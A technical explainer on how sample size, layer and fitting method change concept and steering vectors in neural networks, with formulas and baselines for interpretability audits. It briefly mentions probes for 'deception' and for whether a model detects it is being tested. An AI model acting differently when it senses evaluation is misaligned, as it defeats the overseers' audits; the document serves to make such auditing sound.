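# How sample size and layer choice change the concept vectors found in neural networks, and what this means for audits

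## What a concept vector is and how two of them are compared

A concept vector is a direction in a neural network's internal activity that an analyst treats as representing a human concept, such as "striped", "negative sentiment" or "deceptive". Researchers estimate the direction from examples, then use it to detect the concept in new inputs, to test whether the concept affects the network's output, or to change the output by pushing the internal activity along that direction. Concept vectors interest auditors because questions about a model, such as whether it takes an applicant's gender into account, are usually about concepts, while the network contains only numbers.

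The estimated concept vector changes somewhat with the examples, layer and fitting method used, and a finding that relies on the vector may change too. Before asking how much two vectors differ, one needs to know how an analyst computes a vector from examples.

### Activations, layers and readout positions

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the list the previous layer produced. The list a layer computes for an input is called the activation at that layer, and the length of the list is the hidden dimension, written d. The activation represents the input as a point in a space with d dimensions. The language model in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) has d = 2,304.

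In image networks, the analyst partly chooses the hidden dimension. A layer usually holds a grid of positions with many channels at each position. One layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier that Alain and Bengio (2016) examined layer by layer in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, has a 28 by 28 grid and 256 channels. Flattening that grid into a single list gives 200,704 numbers, while averaging each channel over the grid positions gives 256.

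Language models split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and every layer computes a separate activation for each token. To get one activation for a whole text, the analyst has to pick a readout position, usually either the final token or an average over all tokens. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) ran every comparison both ways in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* and often got quite different results.

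### How an analyst builds the vector

The method grew out of linear probes. Alain and Bengio trained a simple classifier on the activations of each layer to predict the class of the image. These probes measure the network without altering it. In ResNet-50, their error rate fell from 0.99 on the raw input to 0.31 after the last block of layers. Alain and Bengio added that the labels can differ from the network's own classes, so a probe can test for information about any factor.

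Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, took the direction that such a classifier finds and made it the object of interest. They called it a concept activation vector, and called their method for testing a network with it TCAV. The recipe has changed little since:

1. Collect n concept examples, which show the concept, and N reference examples to contrast them with. Kim and colleagues used as few as 30 images from a search engine for a concept.
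2. Run all of them through the finished network and record the activation at the chosen layer and readout position.
3. Fit a direction that separates the two groups of activations.
4. Point it towards the concept examples and, if only the direction matters, scale it to length 1.

The simplest fit is the difference of means, which is the average of the concept activations minus the average of the reference activations. Suppose d is 3, the concept average is (5, 2, 1) and the reference average is (3, 2, 2). The difference is (2, 0, −1). Its length is √5, so the unit vector is about (0.89, 0, −0.45). Multiplying each entry of a new input's activation, (4, 7, 1), by the matching entry of the unit vector and adding the products gives a score of about 3.13. The point halfway between the two averages scores about 2.91, so this input falls on the concept side. Its large second entry doesn't affect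 the score, because the two averages have the same second entry.

The alternative is to train a linear classifier. Logistic regression, for instance, models the probability that an activation a shows the concept as σ(α + β·a), where σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1. The weight vector β, which is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary, serves as the concept vector. A classifier gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot within each group, so its direction can differ from the difference of means. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* uses both kinds of vector. It takes the plain difference of means as the concept's direction, computed from last-token activations for 5,000 examples per class. It uses a second direction, corrected for within-class variation, only to measure accuracy.

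Work on language models often uses matched pairs. For each pair, Said and colleagues wrote a pleased and an annoyed message on the same topic and took the difference between the two activations. They then averaged these differences, which gives the same result as a difference of means. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied vectors that contrast prompts announcing an evaluation with prompts that read like ordinary use. Researchers have interpreted those vectors as a measure of whether a model detects that it is being tested. Researchers also build vectors for refusal and truthfulness in the same way, and add such vectors to a running model's activations to steer it.

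Each of these methods always returns a vector. Kim and colleagues warned that even a randomly chosen set of images yields one. An audit team's "deception vector" is therefore not evidence of anything until the team says what it claims about the vector.

### What an audit might claim for it

The weakest claim is that the concept can be read from the activations. To support it, the probe must distinguish concept from non-concept examples better than chance on data that was not used to fit it. Performance is usually measured by accuracy or by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

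A stronger claim is that the model uses the concept. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) rightly distinguish this from readability in *α-TCAV*, since a layer may carry information that no later part of the model uses. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, cites work showing that a probe's accuracy need not reflect what the model does with the information. Evidence that the model uses a concept has to involve the model's output. One can compute the concept sensitivity, which is how fast the output changes when the activation moves slightly along the vector, or intervene on the activation and observe what the model does. TCAV scores summarise the sign of the concept sensitivity over many inputs.

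An auditor may also want to claim that this particular direction is a sound measure of the concept. Good accuracy does not establish that, as an example from Klein shows. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review is positive about the service and 0 if not, and let N be the same for the food. N is a nuisance attribute, a property other than the target that may occur with it. The score T + 0.5N is 1 or 1.5 for reviews that praise the service and 0 or 0.5 for the rest, so it ranks every review that praises the service above every review that does not. T and T + 0.5N therefore both have a perfect AUROC of 1, but T + 0.5N also changes when the review's opinion of the food changes.

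Evidence that a measure is sound has to come from two tests. The score should stay stable when a nuisance factor varies and the target concept is held fixed, ideally by editing only the nuisance, and it should change when the concept changes. Klein treats passing these tests as necessary but not sufficient, since they cover only the nuisances someone thought to name. The tests also examine only what the score tracks in the text, not what the model computes with it, so a sound measure may describe something the model ignores.

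To be sound, a concept vector must also point in much the same direction when it is built from another sample of examples. Accuracy does not guarantee this either. In the small Gemma 4 E2B model, Said and colleagues could predict the sentiment of Yoruba messages with an accuracy of 0.625 (chance is 0.5), but two vectors built from separate halves of the same material had a similarity of only 0.101, on a scale where 1 means identical.

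### Measures of agreement

That scale is cosine similarity, the standard way to compare two concept vectors. Multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on their lengths. For (2, 0, −1) and (2, 1, 0), the products of matching entries sum to 4 and both lengths are √5, so the cosine is 4/5 = 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees.

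Run-to-run agreement is the cosine between vectors estimated in repeated, independent runs. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, fitted each vector 15 times from different starting conditions and averaged the cosine over all 105 pairs of runs. Such a number reflects only the variation caused by what changes between runs. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, keep the concept examples fixed and redraw only the reference examples, whereas Schnoor and colleagues treat both as random. High agreement under the first design does not show that a fresh set of concept examples would give a similar vector, and concept examples are usually scarcer than reference examples.

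Wenkmann and Garreau use another measure, the trace of the covariance matrix, which is the sum of the variances of the vector's d entries across many runs. The trace is zero only if every run gives the same vector, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N as the reference set grows. Unlike the cosine, it depends on scale. Doubling every vector multiplies the trace by four without changing any direction, so traces from two layers or two models can't be compared directly. If the analyst first scales every vector to length 1, the trace equals one minus the average cosine between pairs of runs, so the two measures give the same information.

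Most audit teams have only one dataset and cannot easily collect another. They can still measure split-half agreement by dividing the data into two halves that share no material, estimating a vector from each, and taking the cosine between the two vectors. Said and colleagues divided fifteen topics into groups of seven and eight (28 and 32 message pairs), repeated this for 100 random divisions, and averaged the cosines. They kept all four pairs on a topic in the same half, because otherwise both vectors would reflect the peculiarities of the shared topics and the agreement would be too high.

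The effect of shared material can be large. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) compares vectors for different emotions in a speech model, once using recordings of the same ten speakers and once using separate groups of speakers. Roughly a third of the apparent similarity between two emotions came from the shared voices. Noël's prompts show a similar effect. Two vectors built with the same wording on separate halves of the test items agree at 0.9995, while vectors built with different wordings, all meant to capture the same contrast, agree at 0.37. Split-half agreement only measures the effect of what differs between the halves, so it can't measure how much the wording matters when both halves share it.

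Split-half agreement also underestimates how well vectors from full-sized samples would agree, since each vector uses only half the data. The Spearman–Brown formula, from psychological testing, corrects for this by converting an agreement of r between halves to 2r/(1 + r) between two full-sized samples. Said and colleagues found an agreement of 0.852 for English in Gemma 4 E2B, which becomes 0.92 after correction. The Yoruba figure rises from 0.101 to 0.18. The correction assumes that errors behave like independent noise, and they caution that nobody has established this for activations.

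The same reasoning helps when the two vectors come from different sources. If both are noisy, their cosine will fall short of 1 even where the underlying directions are identical. Under the classical assumptions the expected value is the square root of the product of the two corrected agreements. For Hausa messages by native writers and human translations of English ones, the split-half figures in Gemma 4 E2B were 0.703 and 0.332, which gives an expected cosine of 0.64. The observed cosine was 0.46. Judged against 1, that looks like a serious mismatch between the two kinds of text; judged against 0.64, much less so. (The 95% interval for the observed value runs from just below 0 to 0.97, so not much hangs on this one case.)

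### Why a cosine of 0.9 can mean two different things

Some studies compare a vector from a small sample with a reference vector from a very large one, while others compare two small-sample vectors. The first method gives higher similarity scores when the estimates are equally good.

Suppose there is a true direction t of length 1, and each run produces a unit vector whose cosine with t is 0.9. Each vector is then 0.9t plus an error perpendicular to t. The squared lengths of these two parts must sum to 1, so the error has length √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.44. In the cosine between the vectors from two runs, the parts along t contribute 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the errors contribute 0.19 times the cosine between them. If the errors are unrelated, their cosine is close to zero in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the cosine between the two vectors is about 0.81.

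| Cosine of each run with the true direction | Angle to the true direction | Expected cosine between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.98 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.81 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.64 |
| 0.50 | 60° | 0.25 |

A required cosine of at least 0.9 is thus much stricter between two independent runs than between one run and a reference vector, because each run needs a cosine of about 0.95 with the true direction. When papers use different comparisons, their thresholds can be compared only after squaring the run-to-reference threshold or taking the square root of the run-to-run threshold. This conversion assumes that the runs' errors are unrelated and that the reference vector is close to the true direction.

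It also assumes that the small sample is not part of the large one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures the cosine between each individual activation difference and the average of all of them, as well as the cosines between individual differences. The cosines with the average are well above zero even when the individual differences have nothing in common, because each difference is part of the average. For example, ten mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length each have a cosine of 0.32 with their average.

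Noël reports both kinds of figure. With fixed task texts he designed, a vector from a single item had a cosine of 0.9925 with the vector from the full set, and vectors from separate halves of the set had a cosine of 0.9995 with each other. With another researcher's released prompts, whose surface form varies between items, the corresponding values were 0.138 and 0.931. Either of these last two values alone would be misleading, because the second vector depends heavily on having many items but is fairly stable when averaged over half the set.

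### What counts as chance

Two directions picked at random in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The squared cosines between a vector and the d axes add up to 1, so they average 1/d. A random direction is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so the mean cosine is zero and the standard deviation is 1/√d. With 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. It is 1/448 (about 0.002) for the flattened ResNet-50 layer with 200,704 numbers, and 1/16 (about 0.06) for the 256 channel averages of the same layer. A cosine of 0.1 would therefore be far outside the random range for the flattened layer but unremarkable for the channel averages.

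*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) applies this rule to three models whose baselines lie between 0.014 and 0.018, and counts a cosine as above chance if it exceeds two standard deviations. This threshold is very low. With 1,000 dimensions it would be 0.063, and the Yoruba agreement of 0.101 would exceed it. Yet when Said and colleagues recalculated that agreement leaving out one topic at a time, the 95% interval ran from −0.100 to 0.302, and other ways of dividing the same topics gave agreements as low as −0.117.

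Activations vary a great deal along a few directions in the d-dimensional space and very little along most others. A concept vector's sampling error is an average of these variations, so two vectors of pure noise tend to lie along the same few directions. If half the variance is in eight of 4,096 directions, the cosines between noise vectors have a standard deviation of about 0.17, more than ten times the textbook value for evenly spread activations.

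Shuffled labels give a fairer baseline. The analyst keeps the same activations, randomly reassigns the labels "concept" and "reference", refits the vector in each half of the data and takes the cosine between the two vectors. Repeating this many times gives a range of values to compare with the real cosine. With matched pairs, shuffling means randomly flipping the sign of each pair's difference. Shuffling removes only the link between labels and activations, so the sample size, fitting method and uneven spread of the activations stay the same. *SteerCheck* (2026), a method for auditing steering vectors, uses this baseline alongside fully random directions, which preserve only the scale, and random directions within the eight dimensions along which activations vary most.

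*SteerCheck* points out that a shuffled vector can still overlap with the real one, because the flips rarely cancel exactly and some of the concept remains. If every pair differs by exactly the same vector, each shuffled average is a multiple of that vector, and its cosine with the real one is 1 or −1 unless the signs balance. The shuffled baseline is therefore too wide to be informative when contrasts are very consistent, and an auditor should report the random-direction baseline next to it.

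Clearing either baseline only shows that two vectors have something in common, which may not be specific to the concept. In the speech model studied in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, "angry" vectors from separate groups of speakers had an agreement of 0.65, far above chance. But the agreement between the "angry" and "surprise" vectors was 0.60, so the "angry" vector could almost as well have been labeled "surprise". The label "sad" was more reasonable, because that vector's agreement across groups was 0.58 higher than its agreement with the nearest other emotion.

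## How many examples to collect

Split-half agreement measures how stable a vector is at the sample size a team already has. Before collecting data, the team needs to know how agreement will change as the sample grows, and which kind of example limits it. Reference examples are usually easy to get, since almost any ordinary input will do. Concept examples take more work because somebody has to find or label them. Broden, a labelled image collection used in many concept studies, averages about 50 examples per concept.

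### What more reference examples achieve

Wenkmann and Garreau, in work presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, proved what happens when the n concept examples stay fixed and the number of reference examples N grows. Their main theorem concerns logistic regression with a penalty on long weight vectors. Write β_N for the vector fitted with N reference examples and β_∞ for the vector it approaches as N increases without limit. Then, for large N,

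√N (β_N − β_∞) is approximately normal, with mean zero and a fixed covariance matrix Σ.

The typical error around β_∞ therefore shrinks as 1/√N, and the variance (the trace of the covariance matrix) shrinks as 1/N. Using four times as many reference examples halves the typical error, and using ten times as many cuts the variance by a factor of ten.

The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- The reference examples surround the average concept activation. In whatever direction one looks from that average, a fair share of the reference examples lie that way.
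- The classifier's intercept α falls at a steady rate. As concept examples become a smaller part of the data, the classifier has to give the concept a lower baseline probability, and N·e^α must approach a constant.
- The fitted vector settles on a single limit, β_∞.
- Extreme reference activations are rare enough. Any bounded distribution of activations satisfies this.

The theorem relies heavily on its third assumption, that the vector settles as examples are added. Under that assumption, it establishes how quickly the remaining error shrinks and the shape of its distribution. Deriving the error's variance from that distribution requires one more technical condition, which rules out rare but enormous errors.

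For the difference of means, the result is simpler and holds at every N. The concept vector's total variance is the total variance of a single reference activation, divided by N. The concept average is fixed, so the vector varies only with the average of the N independent reference activations.

The vector's limit, β_∞, matters as much as how fast the vector converges to it. The concept examples enter the equations for β_∞ only through their average and their number. If 50 pictures of stripes include too many zebras, their average will be off, and no number of reference examples will correct it.

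The limit also depends on where the reference (non-concept) examples come from. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, derived the mean and covariance of several kinds of concept vector and pointed out that the results depend on a rather arbitrary choice of these examples. They built a simple adversarial attack that exploits this dependence. Two teams that draw reference examples from different sources can therefore each get a very stable vector, but the two vectors can differ.

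### How well the 1/N rule holds in practice

Wenkmann and Garreau varied N from 10 to 300. At each value they fitted 50 vectors, each with a newly drawn reference set, measured the variance across the 50, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. They tested image classifiers, a small network that predicts income from census data, two language models, and two models that handle images and text together. The concepts were patterns such as "striped", the sex recorded in the census data, and groups of positive, negative and neutral adjectives.

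They fitted a curve of the form a/N + b to each set of results. If the 1/N rule held exactly, b would be zero. The table shows some of the fitted curves for ResNet-50 and BERT, a language model used here to classify film reviews.

| Layer | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, second block | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 7.24/N + 0.011 |
| ResNet-50, third block | 5.58/N + 0.064 | 4.13/N |
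| BERT, encoder layer 2 | 4.02/N + 0.121 | 2.42/N |
| BERT, encoder layer 4 | 4.27/N + 0.096 | 3.27/N |

The difference of means follows the 1/N rule closely, but logistic regression follows it less well. Going from 10 to 300 reference examples should cut the variance thirtyfold, but the fitted curve for the second block of ResNet-50 falls only about sevenfold, and at N = 300 the constant b accounts for four-fifths of the remaining variance. A third method, a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, has a curve of 3.01/N + 0.488 at the same layer, which falls by little more than a third over the same range. Wenkmann and Garreau describe the decline as roughly 1/N for all methods, which is generous for the hinge-loss curves, though they note that some settings converge slowly, as expected of a result about large N. A team that uses a trained classifier shouldn't assume that ten times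 the data will bring a tenfold improvement at the sample sizes it can collect.

The number of examples needed also changes with the layer. Wenkmann and Garreau compared three layers of the income network and found the same downward trend in each, but with substantially different constants. Rescaling the activations before fitting also changed the constants, while the random starting point of the fit hardly mattered. They warn that anyone who moves to a new architecture, layer or implementation has to work out the required number again.

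The measured variances are somewhat too low for an auditor's purposes because the reference examples for all 50 vectors came from the same pool, which for images held 1,000 examples. Repeated draws show how much vectors vary around that pool's average, but a second team with its own pool would have a different average. For the difference of means, this difference between pools adds a variance of a/1,000 to the a/300 that the experiment measures at N = 300, an increase of 30%.

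### A planning formula

How well two vectors will agree depends on the noise ratio, t, which is the total variance within a class divided by the squared distance between the class means. A layer with half the variance is no better if its class means are also much closer together. Multiplying all activations by a constant leaves t unchanged but changes the constants in the table, so a team can't use those constants to predict agreement.

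For the difference of means, the expected agreement can be calculated from t with a few lines of algebra. The formula and the figures derived from it are arithmetic, not experimental results. Let δ be the difference between the true class means and S the total variance within each class. A run with n concept examples and N reference examples produces δ plus an error whose expected squared length is S/n + S/N.

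1. Multiply the vectors from two independent runs together. The shared part δ contributes ‖δ‖². The two errors are unrelated, so the products that involve them are close to zero.
2. The squared length of each vector is about ‖δ‖² + S/n + S/N, which equals ‖δ‖²(1 + t/n + t/N).
3. Divide the first quantity by the second. The run-to-run agreement is about 1/(1 + t/n + t/N).

With equal numbers of concept and reference examples this becomes

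r ≈ 1/(1 + 2t/n), and so n ≈ 2t·r/(1 − r)

for a target agreement r. Suppose t is 20. With 50 examples per class, two teams can expect an agreement of 1/1.8, or 0.56. With 500 per class they can expect 1/1.08, or 0.93.

| Target agreement between two runs | Examples per class, t = 5 | t = 20 | t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 40 | 160 | 800 |
| 0.90 | 90 | 360 | 1,800 |
| 0.95 | 190 | 760 | 3,800 |
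| 0.99 | 990 | 3,960 | 19,800 |

Raising the target agreement from 0.90 to 0.95 takes roughly twice as many examples, and raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 takes about five times as many. Doubling the number of examples raises an agreement of r to 2r/(1 + r), which is the Spearman–Brown correction.

The derivation assumes that the noise is spread over many directions, which makes the errors of two runs nearly perpendicular. Real activations satisfy this only roughly. If half of the variance lies in eight of 4,096 directions, none of them the concept direction, the average agreement at t = 20 and n = 50 stays near 0.56, but individual pairs of runs vary with a standard deviation of about 0.09. A comparison of two vectors could easily give 0.45 or 0.65. Noise along the concept direction does less harm because it changes the vector's length but not its angle.

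The formula also assumes that examples are independent and that both classes vary equally. Random reference images may well vary more than striped concept images. Each class then has its own noise ratio, and t/n + t/N becomes t_c/n + t_r/N, where t_c is the concept class's ratio and t_r is the reference class's.

### When concept examples run out

A team with only 50 concept examples might try to compensate by collecting more reference examples. The next table gives the expected agreement at t = 20 between two such teams, both when they collected their concept examples separately and when they used the same 50.

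| Reference examples | Agreement, separate concept sets | Agreement, same concept set | Cosine of each vector with the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 500 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 5,000 | 0.71 | 0.997 | 0.84 |

With separate concept sets, using a hundred times as many reference examples raises agreement from 0.56 to 0.71, and almost all of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase. Even an infinite reference set would not raise agreement above 1/(1 + 20/50), or 0.714. Unlimited reference examples can at most halve the number of concept examples a team needs.

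The teams with a common concept set agree far more closely. At 5,000 reference examples their vectors are almost identical, but each has a cosine of only about 0.84 with the true direction, an angle of more than 30 degrees. Both vectors contain the same error from the same 50 concept examples, and the calculation counts that error as part of the concept. The squared length of the common part is 1 + 20/50 = 1.4 times ‖δ‖², the total is 1.404 times ‖δ‖², and the ratio of the two is 0.997.

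Public concept collections make it easy for auditors to use the same examples. If two auditors both download the "striped" images from Broden but each sample their own reference images, their results are almost certain to agree closely, and that agreement is very little evidence that either has found the right direction.

Schnoor and colleagues treat both the concept and reference sets as random and also find that the variance falls as 1/N, but their N counts the examples in both sets together. They regard equal numbers of each as the natural choice. They also warn that accuracy becomes misleading when one class is much larger, a problem AUROC does not have. With 50 concept examples and 5,000 reference examples, a classifier that never detects the concept is right 99% of the time.

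Wenkmann and Garreau also varied the number of concept examples while keeping the reference procedure the same. With more examples, the variance of the vectors fell in all four kinds of data. The researchers add that a larger concept set can still be poor if its images don't represent the concept.

A single team can discover the problem if it splits both the concept examples and the reference examples in half. In the case with 5,000 reference examples, each half would contain 25 concept examples and 2,500 reference examples. The expected agreement between the halves is 0.55, which the Spearman–Brown formula converts to 0.71, the same agreement expected between two teams with separate concept sets. Splitting only the reference examples would give 0.994.

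The same algebra shows how to divide a budget. If a concept example costs c times as much as a reference example, and the classes are equally variable, the error is smallest when N/n equals √c. A team that pays 25 times as much for a labelled concept example should therefore collect five reference examples for each one. When the concept examples are already fixed in number and reference examples cost only computing time, Wenkmann and Garreau are right to recommend using many of them for a stable direction. (Their advice for stable TCAV scores is different, because those scores depend on signs.)

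### Checking the published rules of thumb

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Joschka Braun, contains the most detailed convergence study for language models. It uses activations from layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. For each dataset, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 matched pairs. He then drew 25 random subsets at each size, from 15 to 150 pairs, and measured the cosine between each subset's vector and the reference vector. For most datasets, the cosine exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150, and Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for most of them.

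Braun drew the subsets from the same 500 pairs that produced the reference vector, and this overlap raises the cosines. Even if the pairs had no direction in common, the cosine would be about 0.45 for a subset of 100 pairs and 0.55 for a subset of 150.

The planning formula can convert these cosines into run-to-run agreement. For matched pairs, let q be the total variance of the pair differences divided by the squared length of their true average. If the two members of a pair vary independently, q is 2t, and careful matching makes it smaller. Two vectors computed from independent samples of n pairs each have an expected cosine of about 1/(1 + q/n). A vector computed from m of the 500 pairs has an expected cosine of about √[(1 + q/500)/(1 + q/m)] with the vector from all 500. A dataset whose cosine with the full vector is exactly 0.9 at 100 pairs has a q of about 31, and one whose cosine is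 exactly 0.95 at 150 pairs has a q of about 24.

| Pairs | Cosine with the overlapping 500-pair vector | Implied cosine with the true direction | Implied agreement of two independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 150 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The overlap accounts for only a small part of the gap. Most of the gap comes from comparing runs with a reference vector instead of with each other. With a q of 24, two independent teams would need about 220 pairs each to agree at 0.9 and about 460 to agree at 0.95. Braun's default of 250 pairs would give agreement of roughly 0.91. These figures are for datasets that only just meet the thresholds, and most datasets do better.

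Vectors for some datasets need many more examples to converge than others. Braun repeated the analysis with 10 to 100 pairs and ordered the datasets by how well steering works on them. Vectors for the more steerable behaviours converged with fewer pairs, because their individual pair differences already point in similar directions. If a behaviour needs an unusually large sample, its final vector may therefore also work badly. More data will make that vector repeatable, but it won't make the pair differences more similar.

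A shorter paper on the same model and datasets, *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), gives a more optimistic figure. It found that vectors from 5 to 30 examples vary too widely to show differences between prompt formats, whereas vectors from 200 to 500 examples have cosines above 0.99 when the examples are redrawn. For two independent samples of 200 pairs, a cosine of 0.99 would require a q of about 2, far below the 24 implied above. Overlap between the samples probably explains some of the difference. Each dataset has 1,000 examples, so two random draws of 500 would share about 250 even if every example were available. A second team with new questions should therefore not expect a cosine of 0.99. The figure also excludes the effect of changing the prompt format. Vectors from the same examples in different formats had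 cosines between 0.07 and 0.86.

The recommended samples for image networks are much smaller. Mikriukov and colleagues recommend at least 40 to 60 concept images, because the stability they measured improved little beyond that. However, their repeated runs used the same images and varied the starting conditions of the fit. At t = 20, teams using separate images would reach an agreement of 0.50 with 40 images per class and 0.60 with 60.

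*Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models* (2025) cites earlier recommendations of 10 to 20 images and of 50, and compares the importance scores from 10, 20 and 50. The scores were 0.098, 0.084 and 0.115, with no clear trend. The paper then set the minimum at 20, because 63 concepts had that many examples and only 43 had 50. This is a reasonable way to cover more concepts, but a flat importance score doesn't show that the vector's direction is stable. At t = 20, 20 examples per class would produce an agreement of only 0.33. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) does examine direction, comparing vectors from smaller sets with those from 120 "striped" and 75 "steeple" images. The smaller sets are again part of the full one, so the similarity has to reach 1 as they grow, and the point at which the curve flattens depends partly on how many images the experimenters started with.

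### Why the number has to come from a pilot

No fixed number can work for every audit, because the required sample is proportional to t, and t depends on the concept, the model, the layer, the readout position and the reference pool. The differences can be very large even when nearly all of these stay the same. Said and colleagues used the same number of messages on the same topics for English and Yoruba, yet the split-half agreements in Gemma 4 E2B were 0.852 and 0.101. The quantity (1 − r)/r, which is proportional to the noise, is 0.17 for English and 8.9 for Yoruba. Yoruba would therefore need about 50 times as much material for the same agreement. To reach 0.9, the English vector would need around 12 topics and the Yoruba vector around 600. (The Yoruba figure is hardly more than a guess, given how uncertain the 0.101 is.)

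A small pilot is enough for a first estimate of t. Suppose a team collects 40 concept and 40 reference examples at the layer it intends to use. Within each class, the variances of the activation entries add up to 180, and the squared distance between the two class averages is 18. Noise in the averages increases that squared distance by 180/40 + 180/40 = 9 on average, so the corrected squared distance is 9 and t is 180/9 = 20. Without the correction, the team would have estimated t as 180/18 = 10 and, for a target of 0.9, collected 180 examples per class when it needed 360. If the corrected squared distance is zero or negative, the pilot has not detected any difference between the classes, and the team should collect more data before planning anything.

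We can also estimate t from the split-half agreement r. With h examples per class in each half, t is h(1 − r)/(2r). The pilot above has halves of 20, so a t of 20 corresponds to an agreement of 0.33. Such estimates are rough. If the agreement had been 0.45, the plan would call for about 220 examples per class, and at 0.25 it would call for 540. Averaging over many random splits removes the effect of any particular split, but the estimate still depends on which 80 examples were collected. A cautious team therefore plans for the upper end of the range and re-estimates t as data come in.

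The pilot can also test whether the formula applies to the chosen fitting method. Under the formula, (1 − r)/r halves whenever n doubles. A team can check this by fitting pairs of vectors from 10 and from 20 examples per class, using separate examples for each vector in a pair. If the ratio falls by much less than half, as the hinge-loss curves suggest it might, the formula will overestimate r for larger samples, and the team should extrapolate from the measured values instead.

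Finally, n should be the number of independent samples, which may not be the number of inputs. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, the "angry" vectors built from two separate groups of five speakers had an agreement of 0.65. If differences between speakers are the main source of noise, raising the agreement to 0.9 would take about 24 speakers in each group, and more recordings of the original ten speakers would make little difference.

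## Choosing the size of the representation and the fitting method

Besides collecting examples, an audit team chooses how many dimensions the concept vector has and which method to fit it with. Both choices change the vector's direction and limit what the team can conclude from a probe's accuracy.

### When dimensions outnumber examples

A linear classifier in d dimensions has d + 1 adjustable numbers, which are the d weights in w and an intercept b. If each training example a has a target score of +1 or −1 according to its label, it supplies one linear equation, w·a + b = target. With up to d + 1 examples in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on), these equations have a solution whatever the labels are. In two dimensions, for example, a straight line can separate any three points that don't lie on one line, however they are labelled. But no line can separate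 the four corners of a square if one pair of opposite corners is labelled +1 and the other pair −1.

Fitting a linear classifier to 200 examples with d = 4,096 gives 200 equations in 4,097 unknowns. The classifier can therefore separate "deceptive" from "honest" with 100% training accuracy, even if the labels are assigned by coin toss. Averaging each channel of the ResNet-50 layer leaves 256 values, which is still too many for 200 images. Beyond d + 1 examples, the chance of perfectly separating random labels falls only gradually. It is still one half at 2(d + 1) examples, or 514 images for the 256 averages.

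The difference of means has a similar problem, although it doesn't search for a separator. Each training example pulls its own class average slightly towards itself, which widens the gap between the two classes' training scores. If the activations are pure noise spread evenly over D directions, with n examples per class, the average scores of the two classes lie about √(2D/n) standard deviations apart. With D = 4,096 and n = 100, the gap is nine standard deviations, so random labels look perfectly separable. If the activations vary as if they had only 50 dimensions, random labels still give a gap of one standard deviation and a training AUROC of 0.76.

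### Held-out data, shuffled labels and control tasks

Testing on held-out examples removes this illusion, because coin tosses for new examples are unrelated to what the probe learned. But the test set has to be reasonably large. With 40 test examples, chance accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, so a probe that learned nothing could easily score 60%.

Running the procedure with shuffled labels tests all of it, including mistakes such as duplicates in both the training and test data. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared 200 mathematical problems with 200 factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with d = 1,024. The held-out AUROC was 1.00 with the real labels and 0.48 with random ones. Training accuracy could have been perfect in both cases because there were fewer examples than dimensions.

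That control shows that the labels are related to the activations, but not how. Nabi also trained a classifier on word frequencies alone, and it reached an AUROC of 0.991. In an earlier version of the dataset, prompt length alone gave 0.994, which fell to 0.66 once the two groups had similar lengths. The probe could therefore be detecting mathematical vocabulary, even though its score is perfect.

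Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, detect a kind of memorisation that ordinary shuffling misses. The experimenter gives each word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. A probe can then do well on new sentences only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe with 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task has a selectivity of only 5 points, so memorisation could account for most of its success. An audit that uses the same 50 company names in its training and test data needs this control, or a split that puts each name in only one of the two sets.

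### Untrained networks

Running the same probe on a network with random weights shows how much of the probe's accuracy doesn't depend on the network's training. This share can be large because a wide random network computes many different functions of its input, and a weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate almost any smooth quantity. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) demonstrated this in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* with a simulated input generated from two hidden numbers. Once the random network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly, as well as it did from a trained network.

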